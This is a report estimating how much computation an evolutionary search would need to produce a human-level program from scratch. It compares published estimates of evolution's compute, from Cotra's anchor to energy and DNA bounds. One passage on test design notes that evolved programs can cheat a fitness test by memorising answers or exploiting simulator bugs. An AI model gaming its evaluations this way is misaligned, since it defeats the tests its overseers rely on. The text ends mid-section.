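# How long it would take to evolve a generally intelligent program from scratch

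## What exactly is being estimated?

In program evolution, a computer writes programs by a process modelled on natural selection. It varies a population of programs, tests the results, keeps the better ones and repeats. People have used it to design antennas and to schedule factory work and exams, all far smaller problems than thinking. But natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so a large enough computer run could in principle produce a program as intelligent as a person. This report estimates how much computation that search would need and how long the machines of late 2026 would take to supply it.

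The comparison between building an intelligent machine and breeding one is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing listed "genetical or evolutionary search" among the kinds of search that work on machine intelligence would involve. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, then proposed building a "child machine", teaching it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared the structure of the machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, recognise their own field in this passage, except that Turing had a person do the judging, while modern systems use an automatic test. Automatic testing makes the search far faster, since a person might judge only a few candidates a day.

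The roboticist Hans Moravec turned the comparison into an argument in the 1970s. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes his analogy with flight. Moravec argued that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it, and that intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then people can produce artificial intelligence before long. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) takes "before long" to mean within centuries. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people should be able to get there much faster because they have forethought and evolution did not.

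Chalmers also lists ways to avoid the conclusion, such as arguing that evolution might have needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He responds by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must explicitly deny that evolution produced intelligence this way. This makes the logic clearer but doesn't establish how much luck there was, and the running time partly depends on that.

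Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that evolution's success is evidence that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that engineers could repeat the search itself. Once computers can run as much selection as our ancestors went through, and do so within a human timescale, evolutionary methods should give comparable results. Only the second argument implies a running time, and estimating it requires a close look at what such a search does.

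### One generation, step by step

Genetic programming (GP) is the main family of methods for evolving programs. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, by Koza and Poli, lists five things a person must supply first: the inputs and constants that programs may use, the basic functions they may combine, a fitness function that scores each candidate, settings such as the population size, and a rule for stopping. The first two define the search space, the set of all programs the search could produce. Once all five are supplied, the computer usually runs without human intervention.

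Their worked example has a population of only four programs. The goal is a program whose output matches x² + x + 1 for values of x between −1 and +1. The ingredients are x, numerical constants and the four operations of arithmetic. The computer begins by assembling four programs at random, which simplify to x + 1, x² + 1, 2 and x.

It then evaluates them. An evaluation is one run of the fitness function on one candidate program. Here the fitness function measures the area between the candidate's curve and the target curve, so lower scores are better. The four programs score 0.67, 1.0, 1.67 and 2.67. None of them matches the target, but x + 1 comes closest, and the method relies entirely on such differences.

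The computer then selects parents at random, giving programs with better scores a higher chance. Poor programs can still be selected, and the best one can be left out. The computer uses the selected parents to make the next generation in several ways.

- It copies some programs unchanged. In the example, x + 1 survives like this.
- It mutates others by deleting a randomly chosen piece and growing a random replacement. The program 2 becomes x divided by x, which equals 1, and its error falls from 1.67 to 1.0.
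- It crosses pairs of programs by swapping a piece of one for a piece of the other. The second program is really 1 + x·x. The computer removes one x from it and inserts x + 1 from the first program, which gives 1 + (x + 1)·x. That equals x² + x + 1, and the error is zero.

The new programs replace the old ones, completing one generation. The run ends here because a program has met the target. Koza and Poli say they contrived the example to finish this quickly. Real populations number in the thousands or millions. Crossover usually produces about 90 per cent of the new programs, copying 8 per cent and mutation 1 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent come from operations that change a program's overall layout, such as adding a subroutine.

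Suppose a slightly more realistic run has a population of 1,000 programs, lasts 50 generations, and uses a fitness function that takes 10^6 arithmetic operations per candidate. The run needs 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 evaluations, or 50,000 × 10^6 = 5 × 10^10 operations in total. This total leaves out the work of copying and splicing programs, but the omission is usually harmless because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, testing the candidates is typically the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation.

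### From operations to years

Computer scientists count arithmetic work in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them. The two are easy to confuse because many authors write FLOPS for the rate. When Shulman and Bostrom published, the world's fastest supercomputer, the Japanese K computer, performed about 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the K computer could do about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

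Estimates of the computation needed to evolve intelligence vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude and ignore factors of two or three. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^19 is nine orders of magnitude above 10^10.

The whole estimate then rests on one identity:

time = (evaluations per run × cost per evaluation × expected number of runs) / computing rate

The estimate includes the expected number of runs because the process is random. Two runs with identical settings can end differently, and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, considers it likely that one success would take many runs. If a run succeeds with probability p, the average number of runs up to the first success is 1/p. The luck that worries Chalmers affects this average. Shulman and Bostrom likewise point out that evolution might need trials on a great many planets to produce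 human-level intelligence once, in which case Earth would be among the lucky few.

The terms depend on one another, so multiplying separate estimates of them can be misleading. A bigger population or a longer run requires more evaluations but raises the chance of success. A crude test uses less compute per evaluation, but it may favor the wrong programs so often that the search needs far more evaluations or never succeeds. An analyst who takes the lowest plausible figure for each term separately may therefore be describing a search that nobody could run.

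The identity also leaves out a limit on parallelism. Many processors can share the work of testing the candidates within one generation, which is why McDermott and O'Reilly call evolutionary computation "embarrassingly parallel". But generations must run in sequence, because the computer cannot breed the next one until it has scored enough of the current one to choose parents. The total time is therefore at least the number of generations multiplied by the time one evaluation takes, however many processors are used.

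The figures below apply both rules to the run of 1,000 programs, assuming that each processor performs 10^10 FLOP/s and that a single evaluation cannot be split between processors.

| Case | Total FLOP | Time on one processor | Shortest time with unlimited processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 FLOP per evaluation, every run succeeds | 5 × 10^10 | 5 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| The same, but 1 run in 100 succeeds | 5 × 10^12 | about 8 minutes | 0.005 seconds |
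| 10^15 FLOP per evaluation, every run succeeds | 5 × 10^19 | about 158 years | about 58 days |

If many runs are needed before one succeeds, the total computation multiplies but the minimum time stays the same, because the runs can happen in parallel. Slow evaluation of each program increases both.

Yampolskiy cites an estimate from Livnat and Papadimitriou's *Sex as an Algorithm* that life has gone through about 10^12 generations since it began some 3.5 billion years ago. He suggests that computers might produce offspring in milliseconds and so repeat the process in a few years. At exactly one millisecond per generation, 10^12 generations would take about 32 years, and at one second each they would take about 32,000. These are poor predictions for an artificial search, though, because most of those generations consisted of organisms that lived for a day or less and had no nervous system.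 If a search could start from the point where nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, and generations since then lasted a year on average, it would need fewer than 10^9 generations. At one second each, these would take at most about 32 years, but one second may not be enough to test anything resembling a mind.

### How intelligent, and how much from scratch

In this report, a generally intelligent program is one that matches human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Shulman and Bostrom's definition of human-level AI. They add that a system at exactly the human level in everything is improbable, since software already beats people in many fields. A program that qualifies would be well above the human level in much of what it does, and when it qualifies would depend on its weakest abilities. Chalmers uses a looser definition, intelligence at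 least equal to that of an average human, and grants that this presupposes a measure for comparing people and machines. Muehlhauser (2012) defines intelligence without reference to humans, as an agent's capacity to optimise the world efficiently, across many domains, according to its preferences. That definition is useful for comparing systems, but it sets no threshold for general intelligence, so it can't be used to estimate how long evolving a generally intelligent program would take.

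A lower target changes both the estimate and the kind of evidence available. Yampolskiy asks only about "non-trivial software", meaning a program that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write. In 2018 he found no case in which program evolution had produced such a program from scratch and without human assistance. Still, one could estimate the time for one-hour programs by running experiments on ten-minute programs and extrapolating. No experiment comes close to producing general intelligence, which is the main reason for using evidence from natural evolution.

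The definition also leaves open whether the program is already intelligent when the search finds it. It might be what Turing called a child machine, which could reach human performance only after a long education. Each evaluation would then have to include enough teaching to tell a promising learner from a hopeless one. Shulman and Bostrom think a suitable fitness function would plausibly have to simulate brain development and learning as well as cognition, which would take far more than the toy run's 10^6 operations per evaluation.

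"From scratch" means that the search starts from random or trivial programs, without drawing content from an existing intelligent program or trained model. Yampolskiy similarly allows the search to use existing software components, but not to start from an earlier version of the target program. Even a search from scratch depends on some human choices. In ordinary genetic programming, someone has already chosen the basic functions and written the fitness function, and those choices can carry a good deal of knowledge about the problem.

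In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) orders the possible starting points by how much the designer assumes. With the fewest assumptions, the designer specifies only something like a simple physics, and even self-replication has to emerge. At the next level, the designer provides replicating programs but lets the rules of mutation and reproduction evolve along with them. Conventional evolutionary algorithms fix those rules by hand. Ordinary machine learning assumes the most, since people design the system and leave the rest to a training procedure. According to Hannun, any built-in assumption may be wrong and may prevent the system from becoming intelligent, but removing assumptions probably requires much more computation, because most of it goes into behaviour of no interest.

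The definition used here covers everything on Hannun's scale up to and including conventional evolutionary algorithms. It allows hand-written rules and a carefully designed test, and it allows evolved programs to learn during their evaluation, provided the computation used for learning is counted. It excludes a search in which a trained language model proposes the changes, because such a model already contains a great deal of human knowledge. The search would then be improving on existing intelligence, which could take far less time.

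### Two routes to the numerator

Nobody has measured the terms above the line for a generally intelligent program, so they have to be estimated indirectly. One way is to extrapolate from existing work on program evolution. Koza and Poli list 36 results that they consider competitive with human work, and for runs of this kind researchers can record the population size, the number of generations and the computing time. From these records one can estimate how fast the number of evaluations grows as programs get longer and tasks get harder, and then extend the trend. But the programs measured are very small compared with a generally intelligent one, and nothing guarantees that the trend holds that far.

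The other route starts from natural evolution, which did produce general intelligence. It takes the computation that evolution used and subtracts whatever a designer could avoid. One such starting point is Ajeya Cotra's evolution anchor, which estimates about 10^41 FLOP for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. This total includes both the number of evaluations and the computation per evaluation, so nobody has to know how many organisms evolution "tested". But it covers only one planet's history, and the number of such runs we should expect to need has to come from a separate argument.

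## How much computation did natural evolution use?

Published estimates range from about 10^37 operations to more than 10^50. They differ so much mainly because they count different things, such as the activity of neurons, the copying of DNA or the making and breaking of chemical bonds, though the inputs are also uncertain. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution needed to produce human intelligence from the computation people would need to simulate a similar process. These amounts could differ greatly, because a computer may need thousands of operations to simulate one event in a cell.

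### Neurons

Cotra derived the evolution anchor in a 2020 report. The report uses six comparisons with biology to forecast when people could afford to train an AI system as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. The anchor is the product of three numbers: how long nervous systems have existed, how many animals were alive at a typical moment, and how much computation a typical animal's nervous system did each second.

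To estimate the length of time, Cotra reasons that nervous systems probably appeared around when animals split off from other organisms with complex cells, since virtually all animals have neurons. She dates the split to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds, in a passage quoted in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022). The figure is closer to 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of two hardly matters here.

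For the other two numbers, Cotra assumes 10^21 animals and treats the typical one as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she credits with 10^4 FLOP/s. A worm may seem an odd stand-in for our ancestors. But estimates of wild populations suggest that animals with very few neurons do about as much computation in total as the animals with the largest brains, because there are so many of them. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each would perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, close to the 10^25 of the worms. Human numbers were far smaller for most of our history, while the numbers of tiny animals have probably stayed similar. The anchor is then:

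10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

People contribute almost nothing to this total. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture below 10^7. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 10^7 people would perform about 3 × 10^35 FLOP in a million years, a few millionths of the anchor.

Eight years before Cotra, Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They assume that 10^19 insects are alive at once and that each has 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 insect neurons. This average is deliberately generous, because although an ant has 250,000 neurons and a honeybee almost a million, most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They multiply this by ten to include birds, mammals, reptiles and small sea animals, and assume that the resulting 10^25 neurons existed for a billion years, somewhat longer than nervous systems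 have been around.

The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much of its behaviour the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom give figures for several kinds of model. The totals in the right-hand column are those figures multiplied by 10^25 neurons and 3 × 10^16 seconds.

| Kind of neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Total over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| High-level model that treats groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 FLOP |
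| Very simple model of a single neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom state the result as the speed a computer would need to simulate the billion years of evolution in one year. That speed is 10^25 neurons, times the FLOP/s needed to simulate each neuron in real time, times 10^9 because the simulation must run a billion times faster than life. Their published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top matches their most detailed neuron model, but the model that needs the least computation gives 10^34 FLOP/s. To get 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take only 0.001 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the lowest figure they cite, so the published low end looks like an arithmetical error.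 Over the year's run, the published low end comes to 3 × 10^38 FLOP and the corrected one to 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

With that correction, the low end nearly matches Cotra's 10^41. In both estimates, the world's nervous systems perform about 10^25 FLOP per second, and the remaining factor of three comes from the different lengths of time they cover. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates differ in both the number of neurons and the computation per neuron, and these differences happen to cancel. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons between them, each doing about 33 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom have about thirty times as many neurons, each doing about a thirtieth as much.

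Both estimates also depend on the conversion rate between nervous activity and FLOP, which nobody knows well. Cotra took hers from a study of the human brain by Joseph Carlsmith. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Carlsmith reports estimates from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s for one brain, and Cotra uses 10^15. If the figure for a worm scaled in proportion to the figure for a person, the evolution anchor could be anywhere between 10^38 and almost 10^48 FLOP.

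### Energy

We can use energy to put an upper limit on the total computation without knowing how neurons compute. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. *Bits per Joule* gives this as about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Dividing the energy available on Earth by that amount gives the maximum number of bits that could have been erased here. Only reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could escape this limit.

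Ege Erdil, an AI forecasting researcher, uses this reasoning in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* and arrives at 10^45 FLOP, a figure he considers large enough to be a safe upper limit on what evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps. Erdil begins with the 4 × 10^24 joules that the Earth takes in from the sun and radiates back each year. He first charges 3 × 10^-23 joules per erasure, the minimum at a temperature of 3 kelvin, which is about as cold as empty space. That would allow roughly 10^47 erasures a year. He then makes four deductions:

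- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, so each erasure costs a hundred times more
- two to three because nature probably needed 100 to 1,000 erasures to do the equivalent of one FLOP
- four to five because real physical systems use much more energy than the theoretical minimum
- two to three because most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution.

Together these deductions lower the estimate by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, to between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10^36 a year, which comes to 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The full range of deductions would give 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

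The deductions are rough, but some of them can be compared with other figures. In *Natural Intelligence*, Lloyd and Reilly (2025) estimate that 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth and that photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts, which is two to three orders of magnitude less, as Erdil assumed. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so if it performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. Landauer's principle would allow about 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. That is nearly seven orders of magnitude more, which is within the range of six to eight that Erdil's second and third deductions add up to.

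Erdil's split between those two deductions is more doubtful. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the minimum at about 10 erasures per FLOP for calculations with 8-bit numbers, well below his 100 to 1,000. Changing only this figure would raise his limit by one or two orders of magnitude. But if the brain is the standard of efficiency, a smaller deduction for erasures means a larger one for waste, and the total barely changes.

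Life could have computed about 10^45 FLOP if all the energy it captured had powered tissue as efficient as a human brain. Most of that energy went into growing and maintaining plants and microbes. Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s would need about 2 × 10^11 watts at the brain's efficiency, which is between 0.02 and 0.2 per cent of what photosynthesis captures. The evolution anchor is therefore physically plausible, but the energy limit can't show that it is right.

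The same reasoning rules out the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range as an estimate of how much computation evolution used. Their most detailed neuron model implies 10^35 FLOP/s for all the world's neurons. If each FLOP required 10 bit erasures, and each erasure used the theoretical minimum energy, that would take 3 × 10^15 watts, more than all living things capture. The figure makes sense only as an estimate of the computation needed to simulate neurons in great detail on a digital computer.

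Ahuja and Schmidt try to tighten Erdil's limit by replacing the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human. In their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, they count either everything a person eats as energy used for the brain's computation, or only the energy that the brain uses. The upper bounds are about 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP respectively, slightly below Cotra's anchor. Their best guesses are much lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37 FLOP.

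These results look too low. Ahuja and Schmidt say they took the energy that the Earth absorbed over the last billion years and converted it to computation at human efficiency. That energy is about 4 × 10^33 joules. At the brain's 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, it would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP, and dividing by 1,000 to exclude energy that life never captures still leaves 2 × 10^44. A single year's energy would yield 2 × 10^38, close to their best guess for the brain. The version based on food shows the same pattern. A person runs on about 100 watts, so one year's energy would give 4 × 10^37 FLOP, within a factor of about two of their best guess. Ahuja and Schmidt may therefore not have multiplied by a billion years, though other inputs could also explain the gap. They published the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked. Until someone explains the difference, their figures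 are poor grounds for lowering either Erdil's limit or Cotra's anchor.

### Cell chemistry and DNA

Neurons are a recent and small part of life, so several estimates try to count everything cells do. One of the simplest, by the biophysicist Victor Gorshkov, appears in *Life's Energy and Information*. It assumes that living things process information at close to the greatest efficiency physics allows, about 10^-21 joules per bit. Dividing the energy photosynthesis captures each second by that amount gives 10^35 bits per second for all life. At that rate, life would have processed about 10^52 bits over four billion years.

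Lloyd and Reilly start from the same flow of energy but count chemical events. Their unit, the "bio-op", is a small molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. Strong covalent bonds have energies of 1 to 3 electronvolts, and hydrogen bonds about a tenth of that. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 watts can power roughly 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second. Over four billion years, that comes to 10^50 to 10^52 bio-ops.

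Lloyd and Reilly made their estimate after trying to check a 2025 paper by the physicist Philip Kurian and getting very different numbers. They say Kurian's lower bound is ten orders of magnitude below their total because he counted only certain photons in the fibres that support cells. They say his upper bound is eight to ten orders above their total because he assumed that living matter uses all its mass-energy, the E in E = mc², for computation. Researchers evidently still disagree about what counts as an operation when they estimate the computational capacity of life.

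Even for the same activity in a single organ, the total depends greatly on what counts as an operation. Lloyd and Reilly calculate that the brain's neurons, firing about ten times a second, release or bind some 10^19 neurotransmitter molecules per second. Counting the firing of neurons or synapses instead gives between 10^15 and 10^18 operations, and counting only the information in the pattern of spikes gives a few times 10^12. Even on the molecular count, the brain accounts for at most a few per cent of the bio-ops in a human body.

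A third group of estimates counts operations on DNA. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) calculates that living things contain 5.3 × 10^37 bases, the letters in which DNA stores information. Cells use this information by transcription, in which an enzyme copies DNA into RNA, typically at about 30 bases per second. Multiplying the number of bases by this rate gives about 10^39 "nucleotide operations" per second. This assumes that cells transcribe all of their DNA at once, but Landenmark and colleagues say that nobody knows the real proportion. Even actively growing *E. coli* transcribe only about a quarter of their genes at once, and the proportion is probably much lower in the wild.

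In practice, life could not come anywhere near 10^39. The multiplication effectively puts a separate enzyme on every base, but one enzyme covers dozens of bases. The result is also at least 10,000 times Lloyd and Reilly's count of all the bond changes in all living things, even though adding one base to a strand of RNA takes at least one new bond. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (2017) calculates a more realistic 2.5 × 10^29 nucleotide operations per second for the biosphere, which would total about 3 × 10^46 over four billion years.

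Most of this activity has no obvious connection with intelligence. By Landenmark and colleagues' figures, animals hold less than 1 per cent of the world's DNA, and plants and bacteria hold nearly all the rest. A computer scientist doesn't have to evolve photosynthesis or a cell wall. Shulman and Bostrom note that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave this as a reason to expect that a search starting from nervous systems would be shorter than nature's. But they also cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argued in 2004 that some of the relevant progress came before nervous systems. He thought the organisation of the genome is itself valuable, because it makes it easier for mutation to produce useful changes.

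If Baum is right, the estimate should include some of the chemical and genetic work that came before animals, but that doesn't justify using Lloyd and Reilly's 10^50, because a computer can copy a string of symbols without simulating the chemical bonds that hold DNA together. It would have to repeat the search for a good genetic representation, and none of these totals isolates the computation that search took.

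### Organisms

One can also count whole organisms, which correspond to the candidates in a program-evolution run. Shulman and Bostrom report Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Baum made the estimate to show that evolution could not have worked by trying every possible genome, since even 10^40 trials would cover a negligible fraction of them. The estimate covers only the Earth, so it leaves out any other planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

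Almost all the creatures that have ever lived were microbes. Shulman and Bostrom cite counts of 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms alive today, against 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. If microbes had always been as common as they are now and had gone through the 10^12 generations that Livnat and Papadimitriou estimate, about 5 × 10^42 would have lived, a few hundred times more than Baum's upper figure. Many microbes in soil and rock divide far less than once a day, so the real number could well fall within his range.

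For animals, Cotra's figures imply a narrower estimate. Suppose that the average animal lived for 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, which is plausible if most animals were tiny worms. Then 10^16 seconds is enough time for 10^10 lifetimes in succession, and with 10^21 animals alive at once the total is 10^31 animal lives. Each life involved 10^10 FLOP of neural computation, because 10^4 FLOP/s for 10^6 seconds makes 10^10. The evolution anchor can therefore be split into the first two terms of the formula for running time:

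10^31 evaluations × 10^10 FLOP per evaluation = 10^41 FLOP

A longer average life would mean fewer evaluations at a higher cost each, and the total would stay the same.

The table below lists the estimates. Where a source gives only a rate, we calculated the total by assuming that the present rate held for four billion years. Estimates in different units can't be compared directly, even when the exponents are similar.

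| Estimate | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Computation in all nervous systems | 10^41 FLOP |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed | Neurons, in the cheapest simulation | 3 × 10^38 FLOP |
| The same, corrected | Neurons, in the cheapest simulation | 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | Neurons, in the most detailed simulation | 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
| Erdil | Limit set by the Earth's energy | 10^45 FLOP |
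| Ahuja and Schmidt, from food energy | Earth's energy at the body's efficiency | At most 2 × 10^40 FLOP; best guess 2 × 10^37 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, from brain energy | Earth's energy at the brain's efficiency | At most 6 × 10^40 FLOP; best guess 9 × 10^37 |
| Gorshkov | Bits processed by all life at maximum efficiency | 10^52 bits |
| Lloyd and Reilly | Changes to molecules in all cells | 10^50 to 10^52 bio-ops |
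| Landenmark and colleagues | Transcription, if cells transcribed all DNA at once | 10^56 nucleotide operations |
| *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* | Nucleotide operations at a realistic rate | 3 × 10^46 nucleotide operations |
| Baum | Creatures that have ever lived | 10^30 to 10^40 organisms |

Estimates are much larger if they cover simulating life at the level of molecules, as the online essay *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate from the essay's assumptions that this would take 10^60 FLOP. The essay itself gives 10^70, which they think is probably a typing error. Both figures measure the computation needed to simulate a world, not the computation that organisms did.

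### Are neural operations the right unit?

Cotra's anchor adds up all the computation that nervous systems performed, but most of that information was never available to natural selection. An animal might make millions of small decisions in its life, but they affect selection only through how many offspring it leaves. A critic can reasonably ask why the estimate should include neural computation at all.

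*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* claims that if half the offspring in each generation die, the gene pool can gain at most one bit of information per generation. Removing half the candidates provides roughly as much information as one yes-or-no answer. If our ancestors have gone through fewer than 10^9 generations since nervous systems appeared, selection could have added fewer than 10^9 bits (about 125 megabytes) to our lineage. Dividing 10^41 FLOP by 10^9 bits gives 10^32 FLOP per bit.

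That ratio overstates the waste, because 10^41 counts the neural operations of every animal on Earth, while the bits count only the information gained by our own ancestors, and other species were gaining information too. The one-bit limit is also disputable. In a simple model by the physicist David MacKay, whose work Shulman and Bostrom cite, sexually reproducing populations can gain information considerably faster. Still, no plausible adjustment would bring the number of bits close to the number of neural operations.

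If every animal in history had used twice as many neural operations to produce exactly the same behaviour, the evolution anchor would double, but the same animals would have survived and evolution would have done no more searching. The anchor would also double if twice as many animals had lived, with unchanged nervous systems, but then selection would have had twice as many candidates to choose from. Neural operations therefore don't measure how much searching evolution did. The number of organisms tested is a better measure, although it ignores how similar many of them were.

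Neural operations matter to running time because a brain affects how many offspring an animal leaves only by working, and a computer that tests simulated brains has to run them. Selection may use only one number from each life, the number of offspring, but producing that number takes computation. For a search that copies nature's method of testing, neural operations are therefore the right thing for the anchor to count.

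Ahuja and Schmidt raise a more general doubt about using FLOP. Training GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By Cotra's figures, the world's nervous systems performed that many operations about every two seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt write that someone who took the anchor literally might expect today's systems to do only what the most capable nematode can do. The comparison shows that different methods can achieve vastly different things with the same number of operations. But GPT-4 learned from human writing by a method much more efficient than random mutation, so its training compute is little help in estimating how many operations a blind search needs.

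When estimating the computation for a search from scratch, it is best to keep the two parts of the anchor separate, because they can change independently. The parts are about 10^31 animal lives and about 10^10 FLOP per life. Both figures are rough, and the second depends heavily on the disputed conversion from neurons to FLOP. If a search tested as many candidates as nature did but used a hundredth of the computation for each, its total would fall from 10^41 to 10^39 FLOP. The search would work just as well as long as the reduced test still selected the same candidates.

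## What would it cost to test each candidate program?

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP equals about 10^31 animal lives at 10^10 FLOP each. Using 10^10 FLOP per evaluation assumes that each test runs a tiny nervous system from birth to death. A computer search might need far more compute per test, because it would also have to simulate the animal's world. It might also need less, because judging a candidate often doesn't require simulating its whole life.

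Breeding the candidates takes negligible computation compared with testing them. Copying a program of a million instructions and altering a few of them takes about a million operations. Running the program for a day on a processor that does 10^10 operations per second takes nearly 10^15, almost a billion times as many. Testing has no general shortcut, because running an unfamiliar program is usually the only reliable way to find out what it does.

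### What the test has to do

A generally intelligent program must match people at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the test has to sample many kinds of task. Programs evolve to do whatever the test rewards, so a test of chess alone will at best produce a program that plays chess.

A small sample also gives unreliable scores. Suppose one candidate could answer 50 per cent of all questions and another could answer 51 per cent. If each takes a test of 100 random questions, chance typically shifts the difference between their scores by about 7 percentage points, so the worse candidate scores higher more than 40 per cent of the time. With 20,000 questions, the typical shift falls to half a point, and the better candidate scores higher about 98 per cent of the time. Halving the gap between the candidates would quadruple the number of questions needed for the same reliability. Selection can still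 work with noisy scores, as it does in nature, but it needs more candidates or more generations.

The test must also be hard to cheat. Yampolskiy describes a system called AI Programmer that evolved a program to print the word "hi". The program printed it, but also contained random characters with unmatched brackets, which did no harm because the test checked only the output. In a test of general intelligence, a candidate might memorise the answers or exploit a bug in the simulated world, and selection would favour it as readily as one that could think. Designers can make memorising useless by using new questions in every generation, but they can't anticipate every way to cheat.

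Finally, the candidate needs time to learn. Suppose it does as much computation as a human brain, which Cotra puts at 10^15 FLOP/s, and is scored after 20 simulated years. One evaluation then takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 60 trillion times as much as a worm's lifetime.

However, the search would need such long tests only near the end, for candidates that had passed shorter ones. Giving a 20-year childhood to 10^11 candidates, about the number of people who have ever lived, would take 6 × 10^34 FLOP, less than a millionth of the evolution anchor. But short tests might reject the wrong candidates. A foal can walk within hours of birth and a human baby takes about a year, so a test at one week old would select the foal over the baby.

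### The world that neuron counts leave out

Sempere objects that Cotra counted the neurons but ignored what they were responding to. What a neuron does depends on what the animal sees, smells and touches, so rerunning evolution means computing those things too. He compares this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A computer running AlphaGo has to keep track of the board as well as the program itself.

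Ahuja and Schmidt summarise a similar criticism that Jennifer Lin made in a review of Cotra's report. Lin says rerunning evolution would require a complex environment and some way to connect brains to it, such as simulated bodies with sensors and limbs. She thinks virtual reality is already good enough that it won't cause delays, but she expects the simulation could use a significant fraction of the total computation.

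An environment that added a significant fraction to the total would hardly matter in an estimate this rough. Sempere reports a comment from Misha Yagudin, who points out that an extra 10 per cent is within the precision of Cotra's model. If the environment multiplies the total by ten, Yagudin says, the estimate is a mistake, and if it multiplies it by 10^10, the estimate is a disaster. Sempere doesn't know how large the error is, and his examples cover a huge range.

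Minecraft, a video game set in a world made of blocks, requires the least computation. The processor and graphics card that its makers recommend have a combined peak of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. One such machine running for 10^16 seconds, the period that Cotra's anchor covers, would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a negligible addition to 10^41.

Sempere's most demanding example is a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer that performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Over the same 10^16 seconds, it would perform 6 × 10^32 FLOP, which is still negligible. Ahuja and Schmidt use an older weather simulation, run on a machine with a peak of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and get 4 × 10^29 FLOP. They acknowledge that this is too high, because the machine simulates weather faster than it happens. Simulating one day took 1,518 seconds and about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, so simulating 10^16 seconds of weather would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly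 the same as Minecraft.

Each of these figures pays for a single world that all the animals share. Yet a global weather model treats kilometres of air as a single block, which is no use to a worm. We could instead give each of Cotra's 10^21 animals a Minecraft machine of its own:

5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^21 animals × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^48 FLOP

That is fifty million times the evolution anchor. The table compares the possibilities, including two that the following paragraphs explain.

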